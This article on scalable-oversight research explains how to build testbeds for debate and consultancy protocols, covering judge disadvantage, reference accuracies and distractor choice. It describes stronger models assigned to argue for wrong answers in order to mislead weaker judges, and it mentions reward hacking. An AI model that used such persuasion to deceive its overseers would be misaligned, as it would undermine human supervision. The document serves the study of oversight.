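# Building oversight testbeds with measured difficulty and tested wrong answers

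## What an oversight testbed is and why its questions need measuring

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Supervision here means the feedback, much of it from people, that developers use to train a model and check its work, such as labels, scores and critiques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to turn a raw language model into an assistant, people rate the model's answers and training pushes the model toward answers that earn high ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they can't, training rewards answers that merely sound true, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*.

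Researchers have proposed several remedies, but they are hard to test. Scoring a supervisor requires knowing the right answers, and in the case that matters most, nobody knows them. An oversight testbed gets around this by creating a knowledge gap on purpose. It is a set of questions with known answers, plus rules for who sees what. Experimenters use it to test whether a method of helping a weaker judge, called a protocol, lets the judge find the truth. The judge is the person or model that must decide which answer is correct.

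### Sandwiching

Most testbeds descend from a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned it into an experiment. In sandwiching, the model's knowledge of a task falls between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts grade the result at the end. Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model was trained on a great deal of medical research, but also on debunked studies and uninformed social media posts, and the experiment would test whether people with no medical training can get only the good advice out of it.

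Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by replacing the experts with multiple-choice questions that had known answers. Participants could only chat with the model. One group answered questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The other answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the whole story. On their own, participants got 57% right on MMLU and 49% on QuALITY. The model alone, with the best prompting, got 66% and 67%. People and model together got 75% and 77%, still below the published estimates for experts of 90% and 93.5%.

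In each group of five, one member did far better than the rest without help. The top scorer in the MMLU group got 84% against an average of 57%, and the one in the QuALITY group got 89% against 49%. Bowman and colleagues dropped both from the results because people who outperform the model can't show whether its help works, and they acknowledged that this biased the sample. The same questions were hard for four people and easy for the fifth, so whether a set of questions puts a judge at a disadvantage depends on both the questions and the judge, and it has to be measured.

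### Debate, consultancy and the judge alone

Chatting with a model is about the simplest protocol. Researchers have tested debate the most, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. The method is based on the hypothesis that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, which would give the debater with the true answer an advantage even when the judge knows much less than either debater.

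Michael and colleagues introduced a baseline called consultancy, in which one expert argues for one answer before a judge. The experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer only half the time, so a judge who always trusts the consultant scores 50%, no better than a coin flip. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, with a single persuasive source and no one to contradict it. The even split also keeps a judge from scoring well by deferring to the model. As *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) points out, accepting a strong model's own answer would beat any protocol with a weak judge, because current models are mostly truthful, but it would provide no oversight.

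Consultancy has the opposite weakness of being easy to beat. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that this is true of their own comparison, because the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time. A harder comparison is with an unaided judge, who answers without help or the withheld information. If judges do no better after a debate than they did alone, the debate has not helped them, however badly they did with consultancy. An informed judge, who answers with all the withheld information, serves as an upper reference.

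### Items, keys and distractors

Testbeds need the vocabulary that educational testing uses for questions. An item is one question together with its answer options. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, quote a question from QuALITY about a magazine article: "Why does the author tell a story about his vehicle?" The option recorded as correct, called the key, is "To make a point about what has the most impact on the economy". A distractor is an incorrect option, such as "To complain about the price of repairs", which is invented here for illustration. With the key and this one distractor as its options, the question becomes a two-option item, the kind most debate experiments use.

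Suppose 100 judges answer this item without seeing the article, and 62 choose the key. The item's proportion correct is 0.62. A higher proportion means an easier item, and with two options blind guessing would already give about 0.5. The proportion depends on the judges as well as the item, and it might rise to 0.95 if the same judges read the article first. Difficulty is an attempt to measure the item independently of the particular judges. It is the item's position on the ability scale of an item response model, a statistical model that estimates test-takers' ability and items' properties from the same table of answers. A higher difficulty means a harder item. Discrimination is how sharply an item separates stronger from weaker judges. If 40 of the 50 strongest judges chose the key and only 22 of the 50 weakest did, the item discriminates well. If 31 in each half chose it, the proportion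 correct is still 0.62, but the item does not discriminate at all.

### Two experiments

In 2023, Michael and colleagues ran their debates with human experts, most of them from New York University's debate team. The experts had read a science-fiction story from QuALITY that the judge had not. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the difference between debate and consultancy disappeared.

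Khan and colleagues kept the hidden story and got a positive result with models, using copies of GPT-4-Turbo as debaters. At each turn, the model drafted 16 arguments and a second model picked the most persuasive. Debates ran for three rounds. Debaters could write up to 150 words per argument and consultants up to 300, so that the judge read about the same amount under either protocol. A checking tool marked every quotation that matched the story word for word, so judges knew which quotations they could trust.

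| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Informed | 92.5% | 89% (earlier estimate by QuALITY's makers) |

Khan and colleagues also express such results as the share of the gap that a protocol recovers:

(protocol accuracy − unaided accuracy) / (informed accuracy − unaided accuracy)

For the model judge in the table, debate recovers (76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 63% of the gap. Consultancy recovers about 13%.

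In the human column, the debate and consultancy figures come from 21 people judging 47 questions, but the unaided 60% comes from a separate batch of 24, because nobody could judge the same question twice with a fresh mind. Khan and colleagues note that batches may vary in difficulty, so the rise from 60% to 88% combines the effect of debate with any difference between the two batches. That difference could explain a gap of five points, but probably not one of 28.

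Kenton and colleagues asked whether the result would hold beyond one reading test. They built nine tasks of 128 questions each. All the judges were models, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5, which also did the debating. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Those six covered exam questions, mathematics, logic, common misconceptions, graduate-level science and questions with images.

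Debate beat consultancy on all types of task, though Kenton and colleagues had only one task with image questions. Results were mixed when they compared debate with a judge working alone. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no significant difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1), and made both Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 do worse. The difference on the image questions was also not significant (p = 0.11). Kenton and colleagues discount the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, as too weak to follow the arguments and the strongest, Gemini Pro 1.5, as no weaker than the debaters. Even for the other two judges, the benefit was small or absent on tasks without a hidden article.

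### What changed besides the protocol

The two teams' experiments differ in nearly everything, including their results, which at first seem to show that debate works in one case and mostly doesn't in the other.

| | Khan and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | One bank, screened to be hard but unambiguous | Nine tasks from existing datasets |
| Distractor | The most tempting one, by readers' ratings | Usually a random wrong option |
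| Withheld from the judge | The story | An article in three tasks, nothing in six |
| Judges | People and models | Models only |
| Debaters | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 drafts | Gemini Pro 1.5, best of 4 drafts |

Any of the first four rows could produce the disagreement without debate being any better or worse as a protocol. For example, if a protocol corrects half of a judge's mistakes and introduces no new ones, a judge with an unaided score of 48% gains 26 points, while a judge who starts at 90% gains five. On 128 questions, five points is about six answers, which a researcher could easily mistake for noise even though the protocol helped both judges equally well.

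The distractor also matters, because a tempting wrong answer lowers the unaided judge's accuracy and gives the dishonest debater material to argue with. A weak one may do neither. Khan and colleagues found that on datasets such as MMLU, models assigned the wrong answer often conceded, which reveals the correct answer to the judge.

For their QuALITY task, Kenton and colleagues drew on the same two-option questions that Khan and colleagues had prepared, and the two teams' results on it agree, even though they used different debaters and judges. This agreement counts against the simplest explanation, that one team ran debate badly. It does not show which feature of the questions is responsible, because the questions combine several: they are hard and unambiguous, include a tempting distractor, and depend on a story hidden from the judge.

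The hidden text is the obvious candidate to explain debate's advantage. The other two tasks with a hidden article lacked the careful screening, and debate still won on the three tasks taken together. Khan and colleagues also tried debate with nothing hidden. On ten standard benchmarks, with the same model as debater and judge, debate did worse than direct answering on all but TruthfulQA, a test built around popular falsehoods. A weaker judge, Claude 2, did not benefit from GPT-4 debaters either. But these benchmarks also used different questions, and the judge already scored above 70% on them without help, so the results can't separate the effect of hiding the text from the effect of a low starting score.

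Kenton and colleagues came closest to separating them. They used GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, once on its own and once with an expert's explanation that only the debaters could read. The questions stay the same, but the explanation makes the debaters better informed, so the judge's disadvantage is not the only thing that changes.

### Newer results, same difficulty

Two years of further experiments have not settled the matter. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, decline to reconcile the two earlier results because the protocol, task and judges all differ. In their version, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second model, the critic, agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge who sees the whole problem decides whether the solution is correct. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of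 debater and judge, so it can do so even when no text is hidden from the judge. In all three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. But debate did better in both logic pairings and in only one of the three programming pairings. The logic problems were also much harder for the judges, who solved 12.5% and 29% of them alone, compared with 52% to 65% of the programming problems. Elasky and colleagues say they can't cleanly separate their explanation from broader differences in capability.

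The ranking of protocols can also change with the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a cooperative protocol in which two consultants work through their disagreement step by step. The cooperative protocol did 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with stronger ones.

People and models can also differ widely in their starting accuracy on the same items. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 two-option items on little-known technologies and recorded each judge's answer before and after a debate. Human judges, recruited so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, rose from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy. Five commercial models started between 85% and 93%, and only one improved significantly. Debate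 may not help models, or the items may have been too easy for them to show a gain. When Carro and colleagues instructed half the model judges to hold false beliefs, starting accuracy fell to between 50% and 54%, and the gains ranged from zero to about ten points, depending on the model. Lack of room to improve therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it could only be considered because the study measured starting accuracy.

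Such results now matter for how developers train models. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that training with debate makes a model less prone to reward hacking than standard training on an AI judge's feedback does. Reward hacking means earning high scores without doing the task properly. A developer choosing a training protocol will want to know which one helps a weak judge, but cannot learn this from experiments whose questions differ in unmeasured ways. Which properties of the questions must a researcher measure before treating a difference in judges' scores as evidence about the protocol?

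## Choosing what puts the judge at a disadvantage

The first thing to measure is the size of the judge's disadvantage. Researchers have put judges at a disadvantage by withholding a text, limiting their time, picking judges who lack expertise, denying them a tool that the model has, or using a weaker model as the judge. Each method imitates a different real situation. Each can fail unnoticed, because a judge who seems disadvantaged may know the answers anyway.

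### Three reference accuracies

Before running any protocol, the builder needs to know how often the unaided judge, the informed judge, and the helper working alone answer each item correctly. The helper is the stronger model that will later debate or advise. When working alone, it has the same text and tools it will have during the protocol. The figures below are invented and are for two-option items.

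| Unaided judge | Informed judge | Helper alone | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.96 | The judge lacks something the helper has, and could use it |
| 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.96 | The judge has almost no disadvantage |
| 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.96 | The judge can't use the information, or needs something else |
| 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.55 | The helper has little to offer |

Only items that the helper can answer and the judge can't are much use for testing whether a protocol helps. Averages over a whole question set may not show how many such items there are. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 60 of 100 items and the helper knows 80. The helper could know everything the judge knows plus 20 more. Or the two could overlap on only 40, which leaves 40 items where the judge could learn from the helper and 20 where the helper could mislead the judge.

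*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* defines the gap formally using averages. It assumes that accuracy rises with a single quantity, capability, and calls the judge weaker if its baseline accuracy is below that of at least one of two helpers, or both in a stricter version. It then proves that if no protocol of a certain kind ever hurts the judge and at least one helps, the judge must be weaker than at least one helper. However, a weaker judge may still gain nothing.

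Item-level information about the helper is sometimes easy to get. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with a model's help, but only on the 611 examples where the model's confidence was 0.75 or lower. The model's accuracy rose with its confidence, so these were the examples where it was most likely to be wrong and a person had most to add. The experimenters also reran the unaided baseline alongside nine assisted versions, in case raters' performance varied with the time of day or week. An older baseline may also have come from different judges.

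The helper's accuracy is also a baseline for an oversight protocol to beat, and a helper that is nearly always right leaves little room for improvement. The two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested ways of helping people oversee a highly accurate model. Neither found an overall advantage over open consultancy, in which people talked to the model and it argued for whatever answer it chose. As of July 2025, the researchers knew of no public test in which a protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

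### Withheld text

Withholding a text puts the judge in the position of a supervisor who hasn't read what the model has, such as the manager of a coding agent that has gone through a thousand files. It is the easiest disadvantage to create and verify, because the builder can make an informed judge by handing over the text. With human judges, the informed and uninformed judgments need different people or different items.

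The check is still necessary. Kenton and colleagues ran their judges with and without the article on all three of their hidden-article tasks, and they note that the article may be unnecessary in one of them, BoolQ. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions with a short passage, and a model may be able to answer them from its training, in which case hiding the passage does not put the judge at a disadvantage.

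The main objection to withholding text is that the judge could overcome the disadvantage just by reading it. Kenton and colleagues expect superhuman systems to differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and giving the judge a document won't close those gaps. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* goes further, calling withheld information a poor proxy for a difference in capability, since a sophisticated lie can mislead even a knowledgeable judge if it is too complex to follow.

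Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that a judge working alone sees less information than one who reads a debate. The debaters quote the hidden text, so part of any gain from debate may come from the quotations rather than the arguments. A builder could separate the two by adding a group of judges who get the same verified quotations but no arguments.

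Withholding text from the judge is a fair model of many real jobs in which the supervisor lacks the time or access to read everything. It is weak evidence about work that the supervisor could read in full and still not understand.

### A time limit

A time limit imitates a supervisor who could check the work but has too much of it, like a reviewer with two hundred AI-written code changes to approve in an afternoon. The limit leaves the judge's understanding intact, but it affects people unequally. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, one participant scored 89% on five-minute reading questions, apparently because they were very good at speed-reading. A limit in seconds also does little to constrain a model judge, which can process a 5,000-word story almost at once. To verify the disadvantage, the builder compares timed and untimed answers to the same items.

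The makers of QuALITY did this on a large scale. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, wanted reading questions that people could not answer by skimming or keyword search but could answer after reading the whole text. They proceeded as follows:

1. Two writers read each article, and each wrote ten questions with four options. Most of the 22 writers had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, and they earned bonuses for questions that proved hard but answerable.
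2. Five annotators attempted each question with 45 seconds per question. They first read the question and options without the article. Then they pressed a button and had 40 seconds to skim the article or search it. The article disappeared, and they had five more seconds to choose.
3. Three annotators, or five for questions in the development and test sets, read the article with no time limit. They answered all 20 questions and marked whether each was answerable and unambiguous.
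4. Pang and colleagues took the majority answer among the untimed readers and the writer as the key. They excluded questions without a majority answer and questions that most readers marked as ambiguous or unanswerable. This left 6,737 of 7,620.
5. They labelled a question HARD if most of its timed annotators had answered it wrong. That applied to 3,360 questions, almost exactly half, and the rest were EASY.

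The payments give a rough idea of how much the time limit lowered accuracy. Timed annotators earned a bonus of 20 cents per correct answer and averaged $1.03 per set of ten questions, so they got about five right. They would have gotten two or three right by guessing.

To set the upper reference, Pang and colleagues gave 367 of the questions to three new readers each, with no time limit. The majority answer matched the key on 89.1% of HARD items and 97.0% of EASY ones. So people who have read the text can answer most HARD items, and the lack of time explains most of the timed annotators' failures.

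These figures are the accuracy of a majority vote, so they should be used with care as references for a single judge. If three readers each answered correctly 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. Real readers often make the same mistakes, so a single informed reader's accuracy on HARD items is probably between 80% and 89%. Khan and colleagues used the vote's 89% as the informed reference for their human judges. A single judge who reaches 88% after a debate may therefore have done better than a typical reader of the story.

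The HARD label is also based on the answers of people who had the article for 40 seconds, while debate experiments usually give judges no article and plenty of time. A question that is hard under the first condition may not be hard under the second. The best model that Pang and colleagues tested without the article got 43.3% on the full test set and 38.2% on HARD items, well above the 25% expected from guessing. A builder who reuses a set of questions but changes the disadvantage has to measure the unaided judge's accuracy again, especially because a label based on five people's answers depends partly on chance.

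### Missing expertise

Using judges who lack expertise comes closest to the problem that motivates the field, in which the supervisor sees everything and still can't tell who is right. This disadvantage is harder to verify than withheld text. Researchers can't make a judge an expert in a subject like physics for one experiment, so the informed reference has to come from different people. Judges may also be able to look up the answers.

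GPQA, David Rein and colleagues' set of graduate-level science questions, addresses both difficulties. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 four-option questions, and the team tested them on other experts and on skilled people from outside the field. The outsiders had unrestricted web access and spent over 30 minutes per question on average. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that they got 34% right, not far above chance, while experts who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the subject got 65%.

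QuALITY's timed annotators failed because they had only 45 seconds with the story, and half an hour would have fixed most of their mistakes. In GPQA, people from outside the field still failed with half an hour and a search engine, which is much better evidence of a disadvantage like the one a supervisor of a superhuman system would have.

GPQA has a weaker upper reference, though, because experts answered only 65% of the questions correctly, and the other 35% could reflect either expert mistakes or flawed questions. Many researchers therefore use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that experts got right and most outsiders got wrong. Because those same answers were used to choose the questions, the gap between experts and outsiders looks larger on this subset than it would if new people answered them.

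The published human scores also don't show how well a model judge would do. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports that GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark came out, and later models have improved substantially. A builder who wants a model judge for these questions has to find one that still gets them wrong.

Pooling answers from several judges can also help more when they lack expertise than when the text is hidden from them. Bowman and colleagues combined the votes of their four unaided participants, weighted by confidence. This raised accuracy on MMLU exam questions from 57% to 66%, level with the model's best score, but accuracy on timed QuALITY rose only from 49% to 50%. Presumably the participants knew different things about subjects such as law and chemistry and could fill each other's gaps, whereas none of them had read the QuALITY story. A team of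 non-experts may therefore have no disadvantage on items that each member would fail alone. The upper reference for MMLU, 90% for a committee of experts, was also hypothesized rather than measured.

Carro and colleagues avoided part of this problem by recording each judge's answer before the debate, which gives an unaided accuracy for the exact judges and items in the experiment. Their debater, Claude Opus 4.5, ranked above all the commercial model judges on leaderboards, but those judges already answered most of the items correctly before the debate.

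Carro and colleagues did not report how often the debater itself would have picked the correct statement. They argue that a debater must do more than know the answer, since half the time it must argue persuasively against what it knows. This is a good reason to measure persuasiveness too, but when a protocol fails, readers will still want the helper's accuracy so they can tell whether the judge ignored good advice or never received any.

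### Missing tools

Judges may also lack software, data or computing power that the model has, as when a supervisor reads an agent's report but cannot run its code. This gap does not affect the judge's ability to reason. Like withheld text, it is easy to remove, because experimenters can give the judge the missing resource and measure again.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried putting the judge, GPT-4o-mini, at a disadvantage by not giving it a calculator. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku argue for answers with and without a calculator. DeepSeek-V3 argued only without one.

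They reported a score of 1.235 for the judge alone. Their formula gives a score of 4p − 2 when the judge assigns probability p to the correct answer, so the unaided judge assigned it about 81% on average. After debates in which both sides argued at the same time, the average was about 85%. In a separate check, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct side more than 90% of the time. Debate did better than every other protocol they tried, but the unaided judge left little room for improvement.

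The calculator also probably made little difference. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues asked a model to create wrong answers with conceptual errors, such as subtracting the wrong way round, reasoning that debaters with calculators would not make arithmetic slips. But a calculator can't expose a conceptual error, so a judge with a calculator would still need to understand the problem. The published averages combine helpers with and without the calculator, and no judge had one, so the experiment can't show how much its absence disadvantaged the judge.

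A more convincing version would use questions that the tool can settle, such as whether a long program passes a test. The judge should then do badly without the tool and well with it.

### A weaker model

Using a weaker model as the judge is cheap, and it imitates a developer who has a small, trusted model monitor a larger, less trusted one. Researchers also use a weaker model as a stand-in for people, but this is doubtful because models trained on similar data may share blind spots that a person wouldn't, and a small model may fail to follow an argument that any adult could. In the experiments of Carro and colleagues, debate worsened the disadvantage of the small open model Gemma-3-4B, whose score fell from 72.3% before the debate to 47.5% after it.

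The most detailed evidence on how weak the judge should be comes from Elasky and colleagues, who tested five pairs of debater and judge on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. The critic was a second copy of the model that proposed the solution, and it could agree or disagree with that solution. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. The gains below are in points of macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

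| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain of debate over consultancy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
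| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

The debater was the better problem-solver in every pair, so by the usual standard all five judges were at a disadvantage. But the size of the debater's lead did not predict which judges would gain from debate. The debater led by 8.5 points in the first pair and 8.7 in the fourth, yet debate added 14 points in the first and almost nothing in the fourth. The small numbers in the last two rows make a gain of more than about five points unlikely, though they don't prove that debate had no effect.

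In the three pairs that gained, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones when the judge saw only the problem and the solution. In the gpt-oss pair the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the pair with Qwen3-4B it was better by only 0.7 points. The helper's accuracy is therefore most informative when it is measured on the same task the judge does. All five debaters were better at checking somebody else's solution than at solving the problem themselves.

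The judges in the two pairs without a gain also checked less often for themselves. Elasky and colleagues read samples of correct verdicts and counted how often the judge had done its own checking. gpt-oss-20B did so in 67% to 82% of the sampled verdicts in two versions of consultancy, but in 16% to 31% in two versions of debate. In the three pairs that gained, the rate stayed at 78% or higher.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a case of each kind in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. In one, a program had to build a tree with a given sum of subtree sizes, and the proposer's test for impossible requests let some through. The critic pointed out that a tree with three nodes has a sum of at least five, so a request for a sum of three is impossible to meet. The judge worked through this argument and rejected the solution, which it had accepted without the critic. In the other case, a gpt-oss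 critic correctly noted that a program gave the wrong output when the input was zero. The judge wrote out a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not have, and accepted the program.

When debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges endorsed wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. The rate at which they rejected correct solutions barely changed. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three pairs that gained from debate, removing all later rebuttals changed at most 6% of the verdicts.

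Five pairs is a small sample, and Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis that fits their own set, "not a law established at scale". Raw capability is also more relevant than the judges' solve rates suggest. Those rates don't separate the pairs that gained from the others, but logic puzzles and programming problems are not on the same scale, and the three pairs that gained were also the most capable overall. Elasky and colleagues say in their summary that debate helped judges above a capability threshold. A critic can therefore fail to help because the judge is too weak to check it or strong enough not to need it.

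A follow-up experiment is more persuasive than the pattern across five pairs, because it changed only the judge. Elasky and colleagues took the programming transcripts from the first pair and had Qwen3.5-122B judge them instead of Qwen3.5-35B. With the solution alone, the larger judge scored 80.1 and the smaller one 66.1. After a debate, the two scored almost the same, 83.7 and 83.3. The gain of debate over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, so most of the arguments' apparent value disappeared when the judge could assess solutions better on its own.

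Some of the judge's disadvantage also came from its prompt, which told it to be skeptical and to verify everything. When Elasky and colleagues removed those instructions, the smaller judge's score with the solution alone rose from 66.1 to 74.6, and the gain from debate halved to 7.3 points. A builder should therefore try several prompts on the unaided judge and keep the best. Otherwise, some of the gain attributed to the protocol will come from offsetting a poor prompt.

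None of this requires a full experiment. Elasky and colleagues recommend starting with a small labelled sample and comparing the critic's verdicts with the judge's. If the critic is more accurate, the next step is to run a few short debates and read the transcripts to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims or only repeats them.

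## Choosing the wrong answers

Most debate experiments start from four-option questions and keep two of the options, one for each debater. The correct answer has to stay, so the builder must choose one of the three wrong answers to go with it. Researchers have made this choice in quite different ways, often explaining it in only a sentence or two.

### From four options to two

Suppose that 40% of unaided judges choose the key of a four-option item, 45% choose distractor A, 10% choose B and 5% choose C. The simplest way to predict how they would do with two options is to assume that dropping options doesn't change the ratios between the shares of judges choosing the remaining ones. Judges chose the key four times as often as B. If they still did so with only those two options, 80% of them would be right.

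| Distractor kept | Calculation | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 / (40 + 45) | 47% |
| B | 40 / (40 + 10) | 80% |
| C | 40 / (40 + 5) | 89% |
| One at random | average of the three | 72% |

Judges would do worse than chance on this question if the wrong answer kept is A, but would find it close to trivial if it is C. Keeping the most popular distractor instead of a random one lowers accuracy by 25 points, almost as much as the 28 points that debate added for the model judge of Khan and colleagues. A difficulty label from a four-option test, such as QuALITY's HARD, may also stop being true when the question is cut to two options. Most judges get this item wrong with all four options, but only 11% would get it wrong against C.

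The assumption about ratios, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, can fail. The judges who chose A may know less than those who chose the key. If judges whose favorite is removed split evenly between the two remaining options, accuracy is 65% against B and 67.5% against C, and the average accuracy against a randomly chosen wrong answer drops from 72% to 60%. The assumption can also fail if A and B make nearly the same claim. Most of A's supporters would then move to B, and accuracy against B would fall below 50%, making the item hard instead of easy.

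A builder can test the assumption by randomly assigning judges to the four-option version or one of the two-option versions and comparing the results with the predictions. With 100 people per version, 65% is barely distinguishable from 80% on a single item, so the comparison should cover many items. If the experiment will use only the two-option version, piloting that version is simpler than predicting its results.

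### How debate studies pick the distractor

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) took their questions from a draft of QuALITY. They kept a wrong option if at least three of QuALITY's five timed readers had chosen it, or if more than half of the people who had read the whole story had named it the best distractor. They discarded questions that had no such option.

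Khan and colleagues used the distractor that untimed readers had named, and screened the questions more strictly. They kept a question only if every untimed reader had answered it correctly and called it unambiguous, fewer than half of the timed readers had answered it correctly, and the question writer's own answer matched the key. For the human experiments, they also read each question with its two options and removed any that no longer made sense, such as those offering "all of the above". Because a judge could see each story only once, only 200 questions were usable in the human experiments.

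Kenton and colleagues mostly used a random wrong option. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, used the option listed right after the correct one, which is effectively random if the options are in arbitrary order. They compared two ways of improving debaters' prompts, one rewarding persuasion and the other correct verdicts. Both methods used the same items, so a weak wrong option would not obviously favor either. But their judges' accuracy is not comparable with that of Khan and colleagues' judges, even though both teams used HARD questions from QuALITY.

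The timed readers' choices show which option tempted people at a disadvantage, while the full readers' opinions show which option people who knew the story expected to be tempting. The timed choices seem like better evidence, but five readers is a small sample. If all five guessed at random among four options, one of the wrong options would get three or more votes on about 31% of questions.

Parrish and colleagues' experiment can be used to compare the two rules. Fourteen paid writers read the stories and wrote short arguments for one of the two options, supporting each with one to three quotations. They earned 10 cents when a judge accepted their argument for a correct answer and 50 cents for a wrong answer, which is harder to defend. Then 194 judges answered the questions with 90 seconds to look at the story. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, with both sides' quotations,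 or with both sides' quotations and arguments.

Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and quotations. Adding the arguments had no clear benefit. Parrish and colleagues suggest one possible reason is that the writers worked independently, so a judge saw two persuasive cases and no rebuttals. Also, 21 of the 91 judges who completed a survey said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading.

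Khan and colleagues later found something similar with model judges, which were more accurate when debaters could only quote the story than when they could also argue. Arguing seems to help the dishonest debater more than the honest one. This makes the choice of distractor matter more, since some wrong answers give a debater much more to say than others.

In an appendix, Parrish and colleagues break down judges' accuracy by the reason for keeping each distractor. About half of the distractors met both criteria.

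| Who had picked the distractor | Story alone | With quotations | With quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Timed readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Full readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The distractors that only full readers had picked were the hardest in every condition. Parrish and colleagues expected the opposite for judges who saw the story alone, because their task was much like the timed readers' task. They suggest that having more time and fewer options may have made it easier for these judges to search for the answer, but say they have no compelling explanation. Chance may be part of it, since an option that three of five timed readers happened to choose will often be less tempting to the next group.

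The rule for choosing distractors also changed how much quotations seemed to help. Quotations added 3.8 points on questions with a distractor that only timed readers had picked, and 9.8 points on questions with one that only full readers had picked. The figures have no error bars and the two groups contain different questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The figures give some support to Khan and colleagues' choice of the distractor that full readers named. They also show that a researcher could change a protocol's apparent benefit by changing only how the distractors are chosen.

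### Wrong answers that someone can defend

A debate needs a wrong answer that a debater can argue for without conceding. Khan and colleagues call such concessions self-defeating behavior and attribute them to training that rewards honesty. Rewriting the prompts did not eliminate concessions on exam and mathematics questions. Rewording a small part of the consultant's instructions even made the problem worse, with concessions on another 3% of the questions.

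Concessions make a protocol look better than it is. Suppose the dishonest debater concedes on 20 of 100 items, and the judge gets all of those right and 70% of the other 80. The judge's overall accuracy is 76%, six percentage points higher than on the items where the two sides disagreed. If the dishonest debater always conceded, accuracy would be 100%, but Khan and colleagues point out that the protocol would then be useless for questions that have no answer key and that the model can't answer.

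Concessions can also distort a comparison between protocols. Every debate includes a dishonest debater, but only half of consultancies include a dishonest consultant, so the same rate of conceding affects twice as many debates as consultancies. A builder should therefore count concessions separately for each protocol and report accuracy with and without the affected items.

QuALITY has few concessions because a long story usually contains something to quote in favor of the best distractor. On technical questions, even experts can struggle to defend a wrong answer. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked specialists, most with doctorates, to write deceptive solutions to GPQA Diamond questions. The team changed the answer options in 19 cases, most often because the specialists felt they could not build an adequate deceptive argument for any existing option.

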